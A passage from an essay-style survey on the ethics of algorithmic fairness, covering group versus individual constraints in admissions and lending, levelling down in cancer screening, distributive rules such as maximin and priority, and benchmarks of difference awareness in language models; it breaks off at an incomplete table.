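| Innocent defendants | Number | Convicted |
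|---|---|---|
| White, strong evidence | 20 | 4 |
| Black, strong evidence | 20 | 10 |
| Black, weak evidence | 40 | 2 |

The jury convicts 20% of the innocent defendants in each group, although it is two and a half times as likely to convict an innocent black defendant when the evidence is strong. The prosecutors' injustice keeps the jury's from showing in the overall rates. Di Bello and colleagues propose asking whether a protected characteristic causes a higher risk of a wrong decision for a person. This test fits the argument from chances better than a comparison of error rates does, but it requires knowledge of causes that the rates don't provide.

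Statistical parity can also hide unequal treatment. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a model may favour a group because of one feature and penalise it because of another. For example, a bank might give people in A extra credit for having a steady job but penalise them for living in certain streets, and still approve half of each group. To test for this, Ferrara measures how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to guess people's groups from those contributions. If the second model does better than chance, the first treats the groups differently. A bank that considers income may fail this test simply because A has lower incomes, so someone still has to judge whether the difference is unjust.

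A more basic difficulty is that a decision can be accurate even when people never had a fair chance to qualify. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan discuss a principle of substantive equality of opportunity in *Fairness and Machine Fairness*. It requires that careers be open to talents and that everyone have enough opportunity to develop the qualifications. If fewer people in A can repay because their schools were too poor to prepare them for well-paid jobs, society violates this principle, but the perfect predictor is still calibrated and has equal error rates.

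Castro and colleagues compare this principle with counterfactual fairness, which requires that the prediction about a person would have been the same if she had belonged to a different group. This measure can miss injustices that concern luck egalitarians. Imagine two women of the same race who each inherit a shop that they can't sell. An insurer's model correctly predicts that one shop is more likely to flood, so the insurer refuses to cover it. A flood then ruins the woman who owns that shop. Race and sex played no part, so the prediction is counterfactually fair, and no comparison between groups would reveal a problem. Luck egalitarians would still object, because she is much worse off than the other woman through no choice of her own.

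### Remedies outside the decision rule

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the conflict between measures seems inescapable because researchers consider only the moment of decision, an approach he calls formal algorithmic fairness. He proposes also reducing the inequalities that affect people before they apply and the harm they suffer if the decision goes against them.

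If better schools and fairer wages meant that 60 people in A would repay instead of 40, the groups would have equal base rates. With 120 loans to give, a perfect predictor would then satisfy statistical parity as well as calibration and equal error rates. Even an imperfect predictor could satisfy all three. These reforms would address the cause of the gap, which moving 10 loans from B to A does not do.

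The mathematical conflict remains under Green's proposal as long as the base rates differ, and the bank has to decide on this month's applications before the schools improve. Improving the schools may also be the government's responsibility rather than the bank's. *Egalitarian justice and machine learning* (Binns, 2021) treats responsibility for justice as a separate question from what justice should distribute. The bank may still have a duty not to profit from the inequality or make it worse.

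A relational egalitarian has another reason to look beyond who gets the loans. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, argues that fair machine learning needs relational equality as well as fair distribution, at every stage of building and using a model. In the loan example, we could ask whether people from A helped decide what counts as a good risk, whether applicants can challenge a refusal, and whether the bank's ratings reinforce a belief that people from A are unreliable. The bank could approve 50 people from each group and still do badly in all three respects.

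What happens to borrowers after the decision can also affect which measure the bank should use. Suppose a public fund paid off the debts of borrowers who defaulted through no fault of their own and kept the default off their records. A default would then do much less harm, so $v$ in the calculation of benefits would rise. If $v$ came close to 1, giving 50 loans to each group would nearly equalise the benefits too, and a luck egalitarian would have a much better reason to ask the bank for statistical parity.

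## Deciding between group and individual constraints

A college or bank that thinks a gap between groups is unjust can impose a group constraint, such as equal admission rates, or change how it compares individual applicants, so that someone who earned a score against greater obstacles counts as better qualified than someone who earned the same score easily. Researchers in fair machine learning usually treat these as rival kinds of fairness and look for a compromise. Binns thinks the two mostly don't conflict, and that people who seem to disagree about group versus individual fairness actually disagree about why the groups differ.

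### The admissions case

Binns imagines a college that uses a model to help choose its students. Applicants from group A have lower scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, than applicants from group B, and they graduate less often. The college wants students who will do well, but it doesn't want to penalise people for circumstances outside their control. Choosing the applicants most likely to graduate doesn't achieve the second aim. Some applicants look better because their parents paid for test tuition, and others really are less likely to graduate because of racism or sexism at the college. The admissions panel should therefore ask what injustices have affected its data before it decides how to measure fairness.

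Suppose the panel concludes that applicants from A face more adversity, and that this explains most of the gap. If it estimates that adversity lowers their scores by 100 points on average, it can use an individual constraint whose similarity metric treats an applicant from A with 1500 points as similar to an applicant from B with 1600. The panel could also act on the same conclusion with a group constraint, such as statistical parity.

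If the panel concludes that applicants from A face no more adversity than anyone else, and that applicants from B spend more time on their applications and study harder once they arrive, it can use a similarity metric that compares the scores without adjusting them. Or it can use calibration, a group measure that lets admission rates differ when graduation rates do.

Each assumption about the cause of a disparity supports both an individual constraint and a group constraint. If unjust structures explain the disparity, the individual constraint uses a similarity metric adjusted for group, and the group constraint is statistical parity. If personal choices explain it, the individual constraint uses an unadjusted metric, and the group constraint is equal calibration. The familiar clash between the unadjusted metric and statistical parity arises because they rest on opposite assumptions. An adjusted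 metric can clash with calibration for the same reason, but then the individual measure is the one that corrects for injustice.

This is a good argument that egalitarians need not prefer group constraints, but it links calibration to personal choice too simply. Suppose adversity lowers the test scores of applicants from A without affecting how well they do at college, so that those with 1500 points graduate as often as applicants from B with 1600. A calibrated model must then give both the same prediction, so calibration supports the 100-point correction. The correction conflicts with calibration only if adversity also lowers graduation rates, for instance because students from A have to work night shifts. In that case the test scores may predict graduation accurately without the correction, and the panel has to decide whether applicants' disadvantage should count against them.

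### A correction that is right only on average

If the college adds 100 points to every score in A, the order of the applicants within A stays the same. With a cut-off of $c$, the college admits someone from A with score $s$ when

$$s + 100 \ge c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s \ge c - 100$$

The correction therefore has the same effect as lowering A's cut-off by 100 points. A college that pursues statistical parity by taking the best applicants from each group also ends up with a separate cut-off for each. If A's cut-off happens to be 100 points lower, the two policies admit the same people.

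This supports the claim that the two constraints need not conflict. But it should trouble anyone who prefers individual fairness on the grounds that it seems to assess people more closely, because the adjusted metric and statistical parity both take account of an applicant's score and group.

A correction for the average member of a group can also be wrong for every actual member. Suppose half the applicants from A lost 200 points to adversity and the other half lost none. The average loss is still 100. Let there be 100 applicants from each group, and suppose that without adversity each half of A, and B as a whole, would have scored 1100, 1200, 1300, 1400 and 1500 in equal numbers. The college admits everyone with at least 1400 points after any correction. These are the numbers it admits:

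| | No correction | 100 points for everyone in A | Each person's actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in A who lost 200 points | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 in A who lost nothing | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 100 in B | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With the flat correction, the college admits 40 people from each group and achieves statistical parity, so an auditor who compared A with B would find nothing wrong. Yet the correction fails both halves of A. People who lost 200 points get only 100 back, and people who lost nothing get 100 points they did not need. As a result, the college admits ten people who would have scored only 1300 without adversity in place of ten who would have scored 1400.

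Even so, the flat correction is better than none. If the losses in A have average $m$ and variance $v$, the average squared error in A's scores is $m^2+v$ without a correction. Adding $m$ points to every score reduces it to $v$. In this example, the error falls from 20,000 to 10,000. If half of A had lost 90 points and half 110, it would have fallen from 10,100 to 100. A flat correction works well when adversity affects all members of a group about equally, and much less well when some are unaffected.

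### Correcting for adversity itself

If the college can find out how much each applicant lost through unchosen disadvantage, a luck egalitarian should prefer to give back that amount, because membership of A is only a sign that someone may have suffered such a disadvantage. Correcting for adversity itself would also help people in B. An applicant from B whose poverty lowered his score by 200 points gets no credit for it under the flat 100-point correction or statistical parity. The second-language exam example fits this approach better than the flat correction does, because the extra credit could go to anyone who took the exam in a second language.

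A relational egalitarian has more reason to accept the flat correction. If hardly anyone from A attends the college, people may come to believe that members of A don't belong there. Admitting members of A could weaken that belief even if they lost nothing to adversity.

To correct for adversity, the college has to decide which circumstances count, estimate how many points each one takes off an applicant's score, and find out who faced them. The estimate is hard because it requires comparing people who would have scored alike if their circumstances had been the same. To find out who faced adversity, the college can ask about family income, schools and first languages, but it will rarely learn which applicants had a teacher who expected little of them.

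Asking applicants about their hardships can also do harm. Jonathan Wolff argued in *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos* (1998) that people may have to reveal things they find shameful to qualify for help. An applicant who could get 50 extra points by documenting violence at home might prefer a college that never asked. Some families would exaggerate their hardships, and rich families could pay for advice on how to do it.

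Imperfect records can still help. Suppose that in each half of A, family income correctly indicates for 80% of applicants whether they lost 200 points. Those whose income suggests a loss will have lost 160 points on average, and the others 40. If the college adds these amounts instead of a flat 100, the average squared error falls from 10,000 to 6,400.

Group membership may add information even when the college has records of family income. If black families live near worse schools than white families with the same income, a correction for income alone will be too small for black applicants. Some adversity also consists of other people's reactions to race or gender, so a woman's gender is better evidence that she has faced sexism than her parents' income is. Group membership is the best available proxy when most members have suffered about the same loss and the college has no acceptable way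 to record it directly. That may be true of teachers' prejudice, but it is less often true of poverty, because colleges can ask about income.

### The demand to be judged as an individual

Some people would object to the flat correction because they think the college should judge applicants on their own qualities, not by their group. Binns traces this demand to Aristotle's remark that we can't always judge human behaviour rightly in general terms. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer calls it individualised or particularised justice, and German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*. The US Supreme Court expressed a similar idea in *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), when it contrasted inquiries into ancestry with respect for "the unique personality each of us possesses".

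Similarity metrics also generalise about people, although the demand seems to favour individual constraints. Once the college has trained its model on its chosen features, applicants with the same features get the same prediction. Even if the college ignores race and gender, it judges an applicant with 1500 points by how earlier applicants with 1500 points fared. Binns therefore regards individual fairness as a kind of group generalisation, in which each group shares a position in the metric. Taking the demand literally would mean giving up predictive models, or at least asking a person to look for facts about each applicant that the model leaves out.

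An admissions tutor who admires a teacher's reference is also generalising, because she relies on her experience of what such references usually mean. Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that even evidence that seems to concern only one person usually depends on generalisations. Lippert-Rasmussen agreed in *We Are All Different* (2011). For him, treating someone as an individual means considering all the relevant information one can reasonably get, which can include statistics about groups.

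This weaker demand still counts against the flat correction if the college could easily find out who lost 200 points. But the applicants from A who lost those points have the most reason to make this demand, because the college treats them as average members of their group and gives back only half of what they lost.

People who ask to be treated as individuals may also mean that nobody should lose a place for the sake of a group's interests. A college can meet this demand and still generalise about groups. For example, it might add points to some applicants' scores because it believes the scores understate their ability, which is an attempt to judge each of them accurately. It would not meet the demand if it admitted extra members of group A purely to raise the group's numbers.

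US policy on unintended group disparities now uses the language of individual treatment. According to an executive order of April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), equality under the law means treating everyone "as individuals, not components of a particular race or group". The order makes it federal policy to eliminate liability for disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination, as far as possible, and tells agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Department of Justice (2025) removed this liability from its rules under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money, from 10 December 2025, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) made the same change in June 2026. The consumer finance regulator dropped disparate impact from its rules on credit (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending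 Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026), and two organisations sued over that rule in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main employment statute, in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. In Britain, the Equality Act still forbids indirect discrimination, even when it is unintended, and an employer can defend a rule only by showing that it is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. EU directives set much the same test, and neither they nor the Act requires equal outcomes.

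### What the rejected applicant can say

In the example with the flat correction, the college rejects every applicant from B who has 1300 points and admits 20 applicants from A with the same score. Binns holds that a rejected applicant from B can't complain merely because someone from A got in with a score no better than his. To object, he has to dispute the assumption behind the correction.

If adversity cost everyone in A 100 points, all 20 would otherwise have scored 1400, so they are better qualified than he is and he has no complaint. If the gap comes from choices people are responsible for, his complaint is sound, because the college is giving applicants from A credit for obstacles they did not face. If half of A lost 200 points and half lost none, ten of the 20 would have scored 1500 and the other ten 1300. He can then fairly object to the ten who lost nothing. Neither he nor the college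 may know who they are, but he can reasonably ask the college to try to find out.

He may also have suffered adversity himself. If poverty lowered his score by 200 points, he would have scored 1500 without it, and the correction is unfair to him even if the panel is right about everyone in A.

He could also accept the panel's account of the cause and still object. Suppose bad schools have lowered the score of an applicant from A and also left her less prepared for the course. He may say that places should go to those who will now do best. Someone who believes only in careers open to talents will agree with him. A follower of Rawls will answer that she has the same native talent and willingness, so she should have had the same prospects. The dispute is therefore partly about what places are for, and evidence about the causes of the gap will not settle it. His objection is stronger if the course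 trains surgeons and the college can't make up for the bad schooling, because some of the harm would then fall on patients.

### Cost, checking and control of the metric

Even when a group constraint and an individual constraint express the same moral view, one may be much easier to use. An auditor can check statistical parity in college admissions if she knows each applicant's group and whether the college admitted them, but to check individual fairness she needs to know how similar any two applicants are. With 200 applicants there are 19,900 pairs, too many to judge one by one, so somebody has to supply a formula for similarity and defend it.

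Binns concedes that decision-makers have no clear process for choosing a similarity metric. Some researchers learn the metric from past data, and others learn it from a panel of people who compare pairs of candidates. A metric learned from data may reproduce the injustice that the college wants to correct, while one learned from a panel depends on who sits on it. A college that writes its own metric may be tempted to choose one that makes its existing decisions look fair. Admission rates are harder to manipulate, though the college can still choose which members of each group to admit.

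The college could sensibly compare applicants with a metric that corrects for adversity, while outsiders compare admission rates across groups. If a large gap remains, the college should have to say whether the correction was too small or the groups differ for reasons it considers fair. The case for requiring equal admission rates outright is stronger when the college has a history of discrimination and nobody trusts it to set the metric.

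The two constraints can also conflict after the metric is fixed. Mendez and Kampik (2025), in *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness*, describe six loan applicants, three in each of two groups. Two people in each group have an attribute that is essential to the loan decision. If the bank lends to those four, the groups have equal approval rates and people with the same attribute get the same decision. Mendez and Kampik therefore treat the two kinds of fairness as complementary. But if only one person in the first group had the attribute, the bank could satisfy both constraints exactly only by lending to everybody or to nobody. Otherwise it would have to give up one constraint or decide that the attribute was the wrong basis for comparison.

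Computer scientists continue to develop methods that pursue both group and individual fairness. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2026) places people in a network whose links represent fairness requirements, then adjusts the data or the predictions to fit those requirements better. Different patterns of links serve individual and group fairness. In tests on standard data sets, the method did well on both bias and predictive performance, although users still have to choose how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

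For simplicity, Pérez-Peralta and colleagues measure how similar people are by the straight-line distance between their recorded features. In the admissions case, this would be the unadjusted metric. A college that combined it with statistical parity would be compromising between assuming that the scores are fair and assuming that they aren't. It would do better to investigate which assumption is closer to the truth and adjust the metric accordingly.

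### Tests of when language models should distinguish groups

The same choice arises for language models, which answer questions about groups as well as about individual applicants. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for these models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as unfair. They wrote eight new sets of 2,000 questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of each set and treats them alike in the other half. One question is about what a clothes shop that bans headwear might refuse to let a job applicant wear. The right answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice.

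Let $A$ be the number of questions on which a model correctly distinguishes the groups, $N$ the number on which it should, and $W$ the number on which it distinguishes them but should treat them alike. Wang and colleagues calculate two scores:

$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{A}{N}, \qquad \text{contextual awareness} = \frac{A}{A+W}$$

A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 on difference awareness, while one that always distinguishes between them scores poorly on contextual awareness. Random guessing scores a third on both.

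In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models. Two of them, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, had scored at least 0.95 on earlier fairness tests but seldom scored above 0.75 on the new tests. Instructions to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would deny it after such an instruction. Instructions to pay more attention to group differences could raise difference awareness, but they lowered contextual awareness.

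Models can also err in the other direction. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked models only whether answering a question correctly required recognising a difference between groups. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, answered yes to 88.6% of the questions, although yes was the right answer for only about half. It was correct on 11.3% of the questions that called for equal treatment. Further training raised that figure to 72.6%, and overall accuracy from 39.0% to 68.8%.

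The first stage of this training also made some explanations worse. For example, the model correctly answered that a Catholic diocese could favour Catholics when hiring a director of religious education, but added that Catholics had a superior understanding of morality. Pan and colleagues then trained it on safer explanations, which reduced such cases by 72.6%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, split the task in two, first asking each model whether group membership was relevant and then asking for its answer. Across ten models and four sets of questions, this gave the highest difference awareness of the five methods they compared in 28 of 40 cases, though it sometimes reduced accuracy. On questions about affirmative action, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna improved from 76.8% to 89.7% for difference awareness, but its accuracy on all these questions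 fell from 60.4% to 51.9%. It had classified group membership as relevant in 96.7% of them, when it was relevant in only half. Its accuracy rose to 85.9% when the researchers told it whether group membership was relevant, so its main difficulty was deciding when to distinguish the groups.

The affirmative action questions have right answers only under a particular view of justice. The answer key supports extra efforts to recruit black Americans as university teachers, where they are underrepresented, but not as sewing machine operators, where the numbers are more balanced. Someone who attributed the shortage of black university teachers to personal choice would reject the first answer, and so might someone who wanted to help everyone from a poor school, whatever their race. Zhang and colleagues also ask the models to choose between "liberty" and "difference", after Rawls's principles of justice.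 These options don't fit the questions well, because Rawls dealt with access to jobs mainly under fair equality of opportunity. Following him closely would require information about what had kept people out of the profession. Wang and colleagues accept that people may hold other values, and advise users to choose the sets of questions that suit their purpose.

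## Checking that equality is not reached by making people worse off

A constraint that compares individuals or groups doesn't determine how well any of them should fare. A hospital might use a model to find cancer on scans. The model finds 80 of every 100 people who have cancer in group A, and 90 of every 100 in group B. The hospital measures fairness by equal true positive rates, and nobody knows how to improve the model for A this year. So the hospital goes back to an older version for patients in B, which finds only 80 of every 100 and raises as many false alarms as the newer one.

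The hospital now meets its constraint. But for every 100 people with cancer in B, ten more go home without a diagnosis, and nobody in A benefits. This is levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better off worse off while benefiting nobody. Someone who believes that equality is good in itself seems bound to say that the hospital has made things better in one respect. Lippert-Rasmussen reports that Derek Parfit found this implausible, because he could not see how a situation could be better in any respect if it was better for nobody. Even people who define fairness as equality tend to rule out levelling down. *The ideal of equal health revisited* reports that the health economists Culyer and Wagstaff called a distribution of health care equitable if it leads to equal health, but immediately added that nobody should achieve this by deliberately reducing some people's health.

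A group constraint can also harm both groups. Baumann and colleagues describe an expensive cancer drug with side effects. They count a cure without side effects as 0, a year with untreated cancer as −0.4, and a cure with severe side effects as −0.8. If a patient's chance of avoiding side effects is $p$, the expected result of treatment is $-0.8(1-p)$, which is better than −0.4 only when $p$ is above 0.5. The hospital treats exactly the patients for whom this is true. Minority patients suffer side effects more often, because the drug's trials did not represent them properly, so fewer of them get the drug.

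To reach statistical parity, the hospital could treat more minority patients and fewer majority patients. A minority patient with $p = 0.4$ would then go from −0.4 to −0.48, and a majority patient with $p = 0.7$ would go from −0.24 to −0.4. Both patients would be worse off, although the treatment rates would be equal.

### How fairness methods level down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, also use a cancer screening example, and argue that levelling down is common in practice. They tested methods from Fairlearn and AIF360, two toolkits for making models fairer. They conclude that many fairness measures close gaps by making every group worse off, or by bringing better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served.

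Most methods look for the most accurate model that satisfies an equality constraint, and this search tends to lower the better-served group. Moving a group's rate slightly away from its most accurate setting costs little accuracy at first, then more and more. To put this in a formula, let the cost be the square of the change, multiplied by a weight $w$ that is larger for bigger groups and for groups whose cancers are harder to find. The search then picks the common rate $r$ that minimises

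$$w_A(r-0.8)^2 + w_B(r-0.9)^2, \quad\text{which is}\quad r = \frac{0.8\,w_A + 0.9\,w_B}{w_A+w_B}$$

With equal weights, the model finds 85% of cancers in each group. For every 100 people with cancer in each group, five in A gain and five in B lose. If a change in A's rate counts nine times as much as a change in B's, the common rate is 81%, so one person in A gains and nine in B lose. This is close to levelling down, but not quite, because someone in A still benefits.

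The loss is easy to overlook. If the hospital scans 10,000 people and 100 in each group have cancer, going back to the older model for B lowers overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. A developer who reported only accuracy and the gap would seem to have removed a ten-point inequality with almost no harm. Mittelstadt and colleagues find that researchers on fair machine learning don't currently do the measurement, reporting or analysis needed to justify levelling down.

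They propose "levelling up" instead, by requiring a minimum acceptable rate for every group $a$:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) \ge t$$

With $t = 0.85$, the hospital would have to find five more cancers per 100 in A and could leave B's care unchanged. If doctors follow up scans from A that look less suspicious, more healthy people in A will have needless biopsies. But some people will also be diagnosed earlier, whereas the ten missed cancers in B benefit nobody.

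### Whether opponents of indirect discrimination must be strict egalitarians

Lippert-Rasmussen uses levelling down against the view that indirect discrimination is unjust as such. He imagines a company that can either hire the best-qualified applicants or insist on equal numbers of English and Spanish speakers, two groups of the same size. Insisting on equal numbers makes the company less competitive, so it hires fewer people:

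| Hiring policy | English speakers hired | Spanish speakers hired |
|---|---|---|
| Best-qualified applicants | 400 | 200 |
| Equal numbers | 180 | 180 |

If we compare Spanish speakers with English speakers, hiring by qualifications puts them at a disadvantage. If we compare them with how they would do under the other policy, it benefits them, because 200 get jobs instead of 180. Lippert-Rasmussen's argument runs roughly as follows:

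1. People who call a rule indirectly discriminatory usually mean that it leaves one group worse off than another, rather than worse off than the same group would be without the rule.
2. A rule can leave one group worse off than another even though both would be worse off without it.
3. If every such rule is unjust, inequality between groups is unjust even when removing it would benefit nobody.
4. Only a strict egalitarian, who thinks it unjust whenever some people are worse off than others, can accept that.
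5. So indirect discrimination is unjust as such only if strict egalitarianism is true and the levelling-down objection fails.

He isn't sure the objection succeeds, so he doesn't base his own case on this argument. He aims it at liberals who oppose indirect discrimination but think large inequalities can be just. If the argument works, they can't say that indirect discrimination is unjust as such.

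Lippert-Rasmussen argues that ending indirect discrimination does not always help its victims, even by removing an insult. The tests for joining the Navy SEALs, for example, exclude most elderly people without insulting them. He adds that it would be very hard to prove that levelling down never happens in practice, and that even if it never did, a claim about indirect discrimination as such has to hold in imaginary cases too.

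Premise 2 can also be challenged on different grounds. By Lippert-Rasmussen's own definition, a rule is indirectly discriminatory only if the disadvantage it causes is disproportionate to its benefits, and he argues that benefits to society as a whole should count. Hiring by qualifications gives 240 more people a job, including 20 more Spanish speakers. It is hard to see how the disadvantage could be disproportionate to that. If it isn't, the policy is not indirectly discriminatory, and a liberal can condemn indirect discrimination without condemning this policy. The argument still works against anyone who infers injustice directly from unequal numbers, such as an employer who treats statistical parity as a requirement of justice.

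### Inequality that is bad in itself, and inequality that someone wrongly caused

Parfit distinguished telic egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself, from deontic egalitarians, who think it is unjust only if people wrongly caused it. If lightning damaged the equipment that serves group B and group B's rate fell to 80%, a telic egalitarian would have to see something good in the accident, but a deontic egalitarian would not.

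The philosopher Sune Holm (2023) interprets the demand for equal error rates as deontic, and argues that this gives its supporters a reply to the levelling-down objection. In the screening case, they could ask why the model finds fewer cancers in A. If its developers didn't bother to collect enough scans from A, they neglected A's patients, and going back to a worse model for B does nothing to make up for that. If A's tumours are harder to see on any scan, nobody has wronged A and there is no injustice to correct. A deontic egalitarian doesn't have to welcome ten more missed cancers in either case.

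This reply makes a group constraint harder to justify. If the wrong is the developers' neglect, unequal rates are only evidence of it, and the remedy is to collect more scans. Lippert-Rasmussen raises a related difficulty about indirect discrimination. Indirectly discriminatory rules are "fair in form", so the complaint against them is about their unequal results, which a deontic view does not treat as unjust in themselves. A deontic egalitarian could answer that a public hospital has a duty to serve all groups equally well. But if that were its only duty, the hospital could fulfil it by serving B badly, so the original objection would still apply.

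### Whether levelling down is better in one respect

Temkin accepts that levelling down makes things better in one respect, but denies that this refutes egalitarianism, because he counts equality as one value among several. The hospital can be right that 80% and 80% is more equal and still act very wrongly. He also questions the principle behind the objection, that nothing can be better or worse in any respect unless it is better or worse for somebody. People who believe in retribution think it is better that murderers are punished, even if this deters and benefits nobody. If we keep the principle, we have to give up that belief along with equality.

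Many people would happily give up retribution. But Ingmar Persson has made a similar point against the usual alternative to egalitarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. If we take one unit of well-being from a rich person and give it to a poor one, on this view the result is better, although the poor person gains only as much as the rich person loses, so the extra value doesn't correspond to any extra benefit.

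Temkin's position is coherent, but it makes little practical difference to a hospital, because he would agree that it should keep the better model for B. A fairness constraint that permits no exceptions gives equality priority over everything else, and Temkin's defence does not support that. Andrew Mason has proposed a weaker view, on which equality is valuable only when it benefits someone. On that view, the hospital would achieve nothing of value by giving B a worse model to make the groups equal.

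### When equal standing is worth a loss

Relational egalitarians can sometimes defend making everyone worse off in one respect, because equal standing is itself a benefit. Suppose an office has doors that open by face recognition. On average they take two seconds for white staff and six for black staff, who often have to wait in front of their colleagues while the camera fails to recognise them. The firm replaces the cameras with a badge system that takes eight seconds for everybody. Everyone now waits longer, but black staff may well think it worth an extra two seconds to avoid a daily humiliation.

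Black staff gain something that matters, so this is levelling down only if we measure time alone. In *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, O'Neill argues that the most plausible forms of egalitarianism don't fit neatly on either side of Parfit's distinction, and that we first need an account of the different ways inequality can be bad. The office delay illustrates this, because it was objectionable for what it did to relations between colleagues, whether or not anyone had caused it wrongly.

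The same defence fails for the hospital. Going back to a worse model for B does not raise anyone's opinion of A, and the hospital still finds only 80% of A's cancers. The change may even damage relations between the groups if patients in B blame A for the missed diagnoses. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that levelling down can itself cause stigma, loss of solidarity and unequal concern. Jackson insulted its black residents when it levelled down by closing its swimming pools.

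### Maximin, priority and sufficiency

Baumann and colleagues set out three group rules that don't aim at equality. In these rules, $E_a(r)$ is the average benefit to group $a$ under decision rule $r$, counting only people with equal claims. In the screening case, these are the people who have cancer, and a benefit of 1 means the hospital finds it, so $E_a(r)$ is the group's true positive rate.

Maximin chooses the rule that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible:

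$$\max_r \ \min\{E_A(r),\, E_B(r)\}$$

Priority to the worse off also counts benefits to the better-off group, but gives them less weight. With $k > 1$, it chooses the rule that achieves

$$\max_r \ \big[\,k\,E_{\text{worse off}}(r) + E_{\text{better off}}(r)\,\big]$$

Sufficiency requires every group to reach some threshold $t$:

$$E_a(r) \ge t \quad\text{for every group } a$$

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a rule of this kind, a minimum rate. It differs from the test by Hertweck, Heitz and Loi that compares how many people in each group have enough.

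Suppose the hospital's third option is to move some specialists from B to A. It would then find three more cancers per 100 in A but five fewer per 100 in B.

| Policy | Found in A | Found in B | Gap | Priority score, $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original model | 80% | 90% | 10 points | 2.50 |
| Use the older model for B | 80% | 80% | 0 | 2.40 |
| Move specialists to A | 83% | 85% | 2 points | 2.51 |

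Under strict equality, the hospital uses the older model for B. Under maximin, it moves the specialists, because that raises the lowest rate from 80% to 83%. Under priority, it also moves them if $k$ is above 5/3, and otherwise keeps the original model. Only moving the specialists meets a threshold of 82%. No option meets a threshold of 85%, so the hospital then has to find more money or a better test.

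Only priority always ranks the original model above using the older one for B. Maximin treats the two options as equally good, since the lowest rate is 80% in both cases, and a sufficiency rule with a threshold of 75% permits both. Neither maximin nor the sufficiency rule requires levelling down, but the hospital needs an extra condition to forbid it. It could break ties in favour of the better-off group. Alternatively, Baumann and colleagues suggest pursuing equality only as far as no group falls below what it would have had without the constraint. B would then keep its 90%, and the hospital could reach equality only by improving A's rate.

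These rules also have a problem because they rely on group averages. The priority formula ignores group size, so with $k = 2$ it would favour moving the specialists even if B had ten times as many people with cancer as A. The hospital would then find three more cancers in A and 50 fewer in B. Even if the groups were the same size, somebody who gives priority to worse-off individuals may prefer the original model. A person with an undiagnosed cancer in B is just as badly off as one in A, and moving the specialists leaves 32 people undiagnosed instead of 30. To favour A, we need a reason to think that its members are worse off in other ways, or that their lower chances are unfair.

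### Recent work on performance and fairness

Computer scientists often describe the choice as a trade-off between performance and fairness. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model does better on one of these without doing worse on the other. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove that every Pareto-optimal decision rule uses a cut-off for each group, based on a person's probability of meeting the target, whether fairness is measured by equality, maximin, priority or sufficiency. Usually the rule accepts people above the cut-off, but in some cases it accepts those below it.

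In one of their examples, a treatment helps people who have a disease and does equal harm to people who don't. The fairness score is the gap in average benefit between two groups. Over most of the Pareto-optimal range, the decision-maker narrows the gap by refusing treatment to the members of one group who are most likely to have the disease, which lowers that group's average benefit. The rule is Pareto-optimal because the decision-maker can't do better at the same level of equality, even though many patients could be better off.

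*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) applies Pareto-optimality to groups instead. Its method, BADR, considers only models that could not do better for one group without doing worse for another, and picks the one that scores best on a fairness measure the user chooses. In the screening case, it would rule out using the older model for B, because the original does better for B and no worse for A. It would then pick moving the specialists, which leaves the smaller gap. In experiments on real data, BADR scored better than existing methods on the chosen fairness measures while remaining Pareto-optimal across groups.

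Such comparisons take the population as fixed, but decisions also change people. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, study a lender whose decisions affect applicants' later credit scores. If $U_0$ and $U_1$ are the average costs of its decisions to two groups, the lender can try to reduce one of two quantities:

$$|U_1 - U_0| \quad\text{or}\quad \max\{U_0, U_1\}$$

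Reducing the first means pursuing equality, which the lender may do by accepting fewer people from the better-off group. Reducing the second is a form of maximin, and in the model it never lowers any group's acceptance rate. It can also leave the lender better off in the end. At the break-even point, the lender loses nothing today by accepting an applicant, so if acceptance makes disadvantaged applicants less costly to the lender later than refusal would, the lender profits from putting enough weight on fairness. To profit from reducing the first, the lender must also gain more from the disadvantaged group than it loses from the other.

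However, a gain for the lender is not always good for the applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a lender that counts only its mistakes can gain from applicants becoming less creditworthy. Refusing someone who would have repaid is a mistake, and the lender makes fewer of these mistakes when fewer applicants would repay.

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows how much can depend on the way people respond to incentives. In its examples, people can comply with a rule at some personal cost, and the decision-maker can change what they gain by complying. In group X, the costs average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. In group Y, the standard deviation is 1. Assuming that people comply when the gain exceeds the cost, the compliance rates work out as follows:

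| Average cost in Y | Rates with no incentive (X, Y) | Incentive that makes rates equal | Rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
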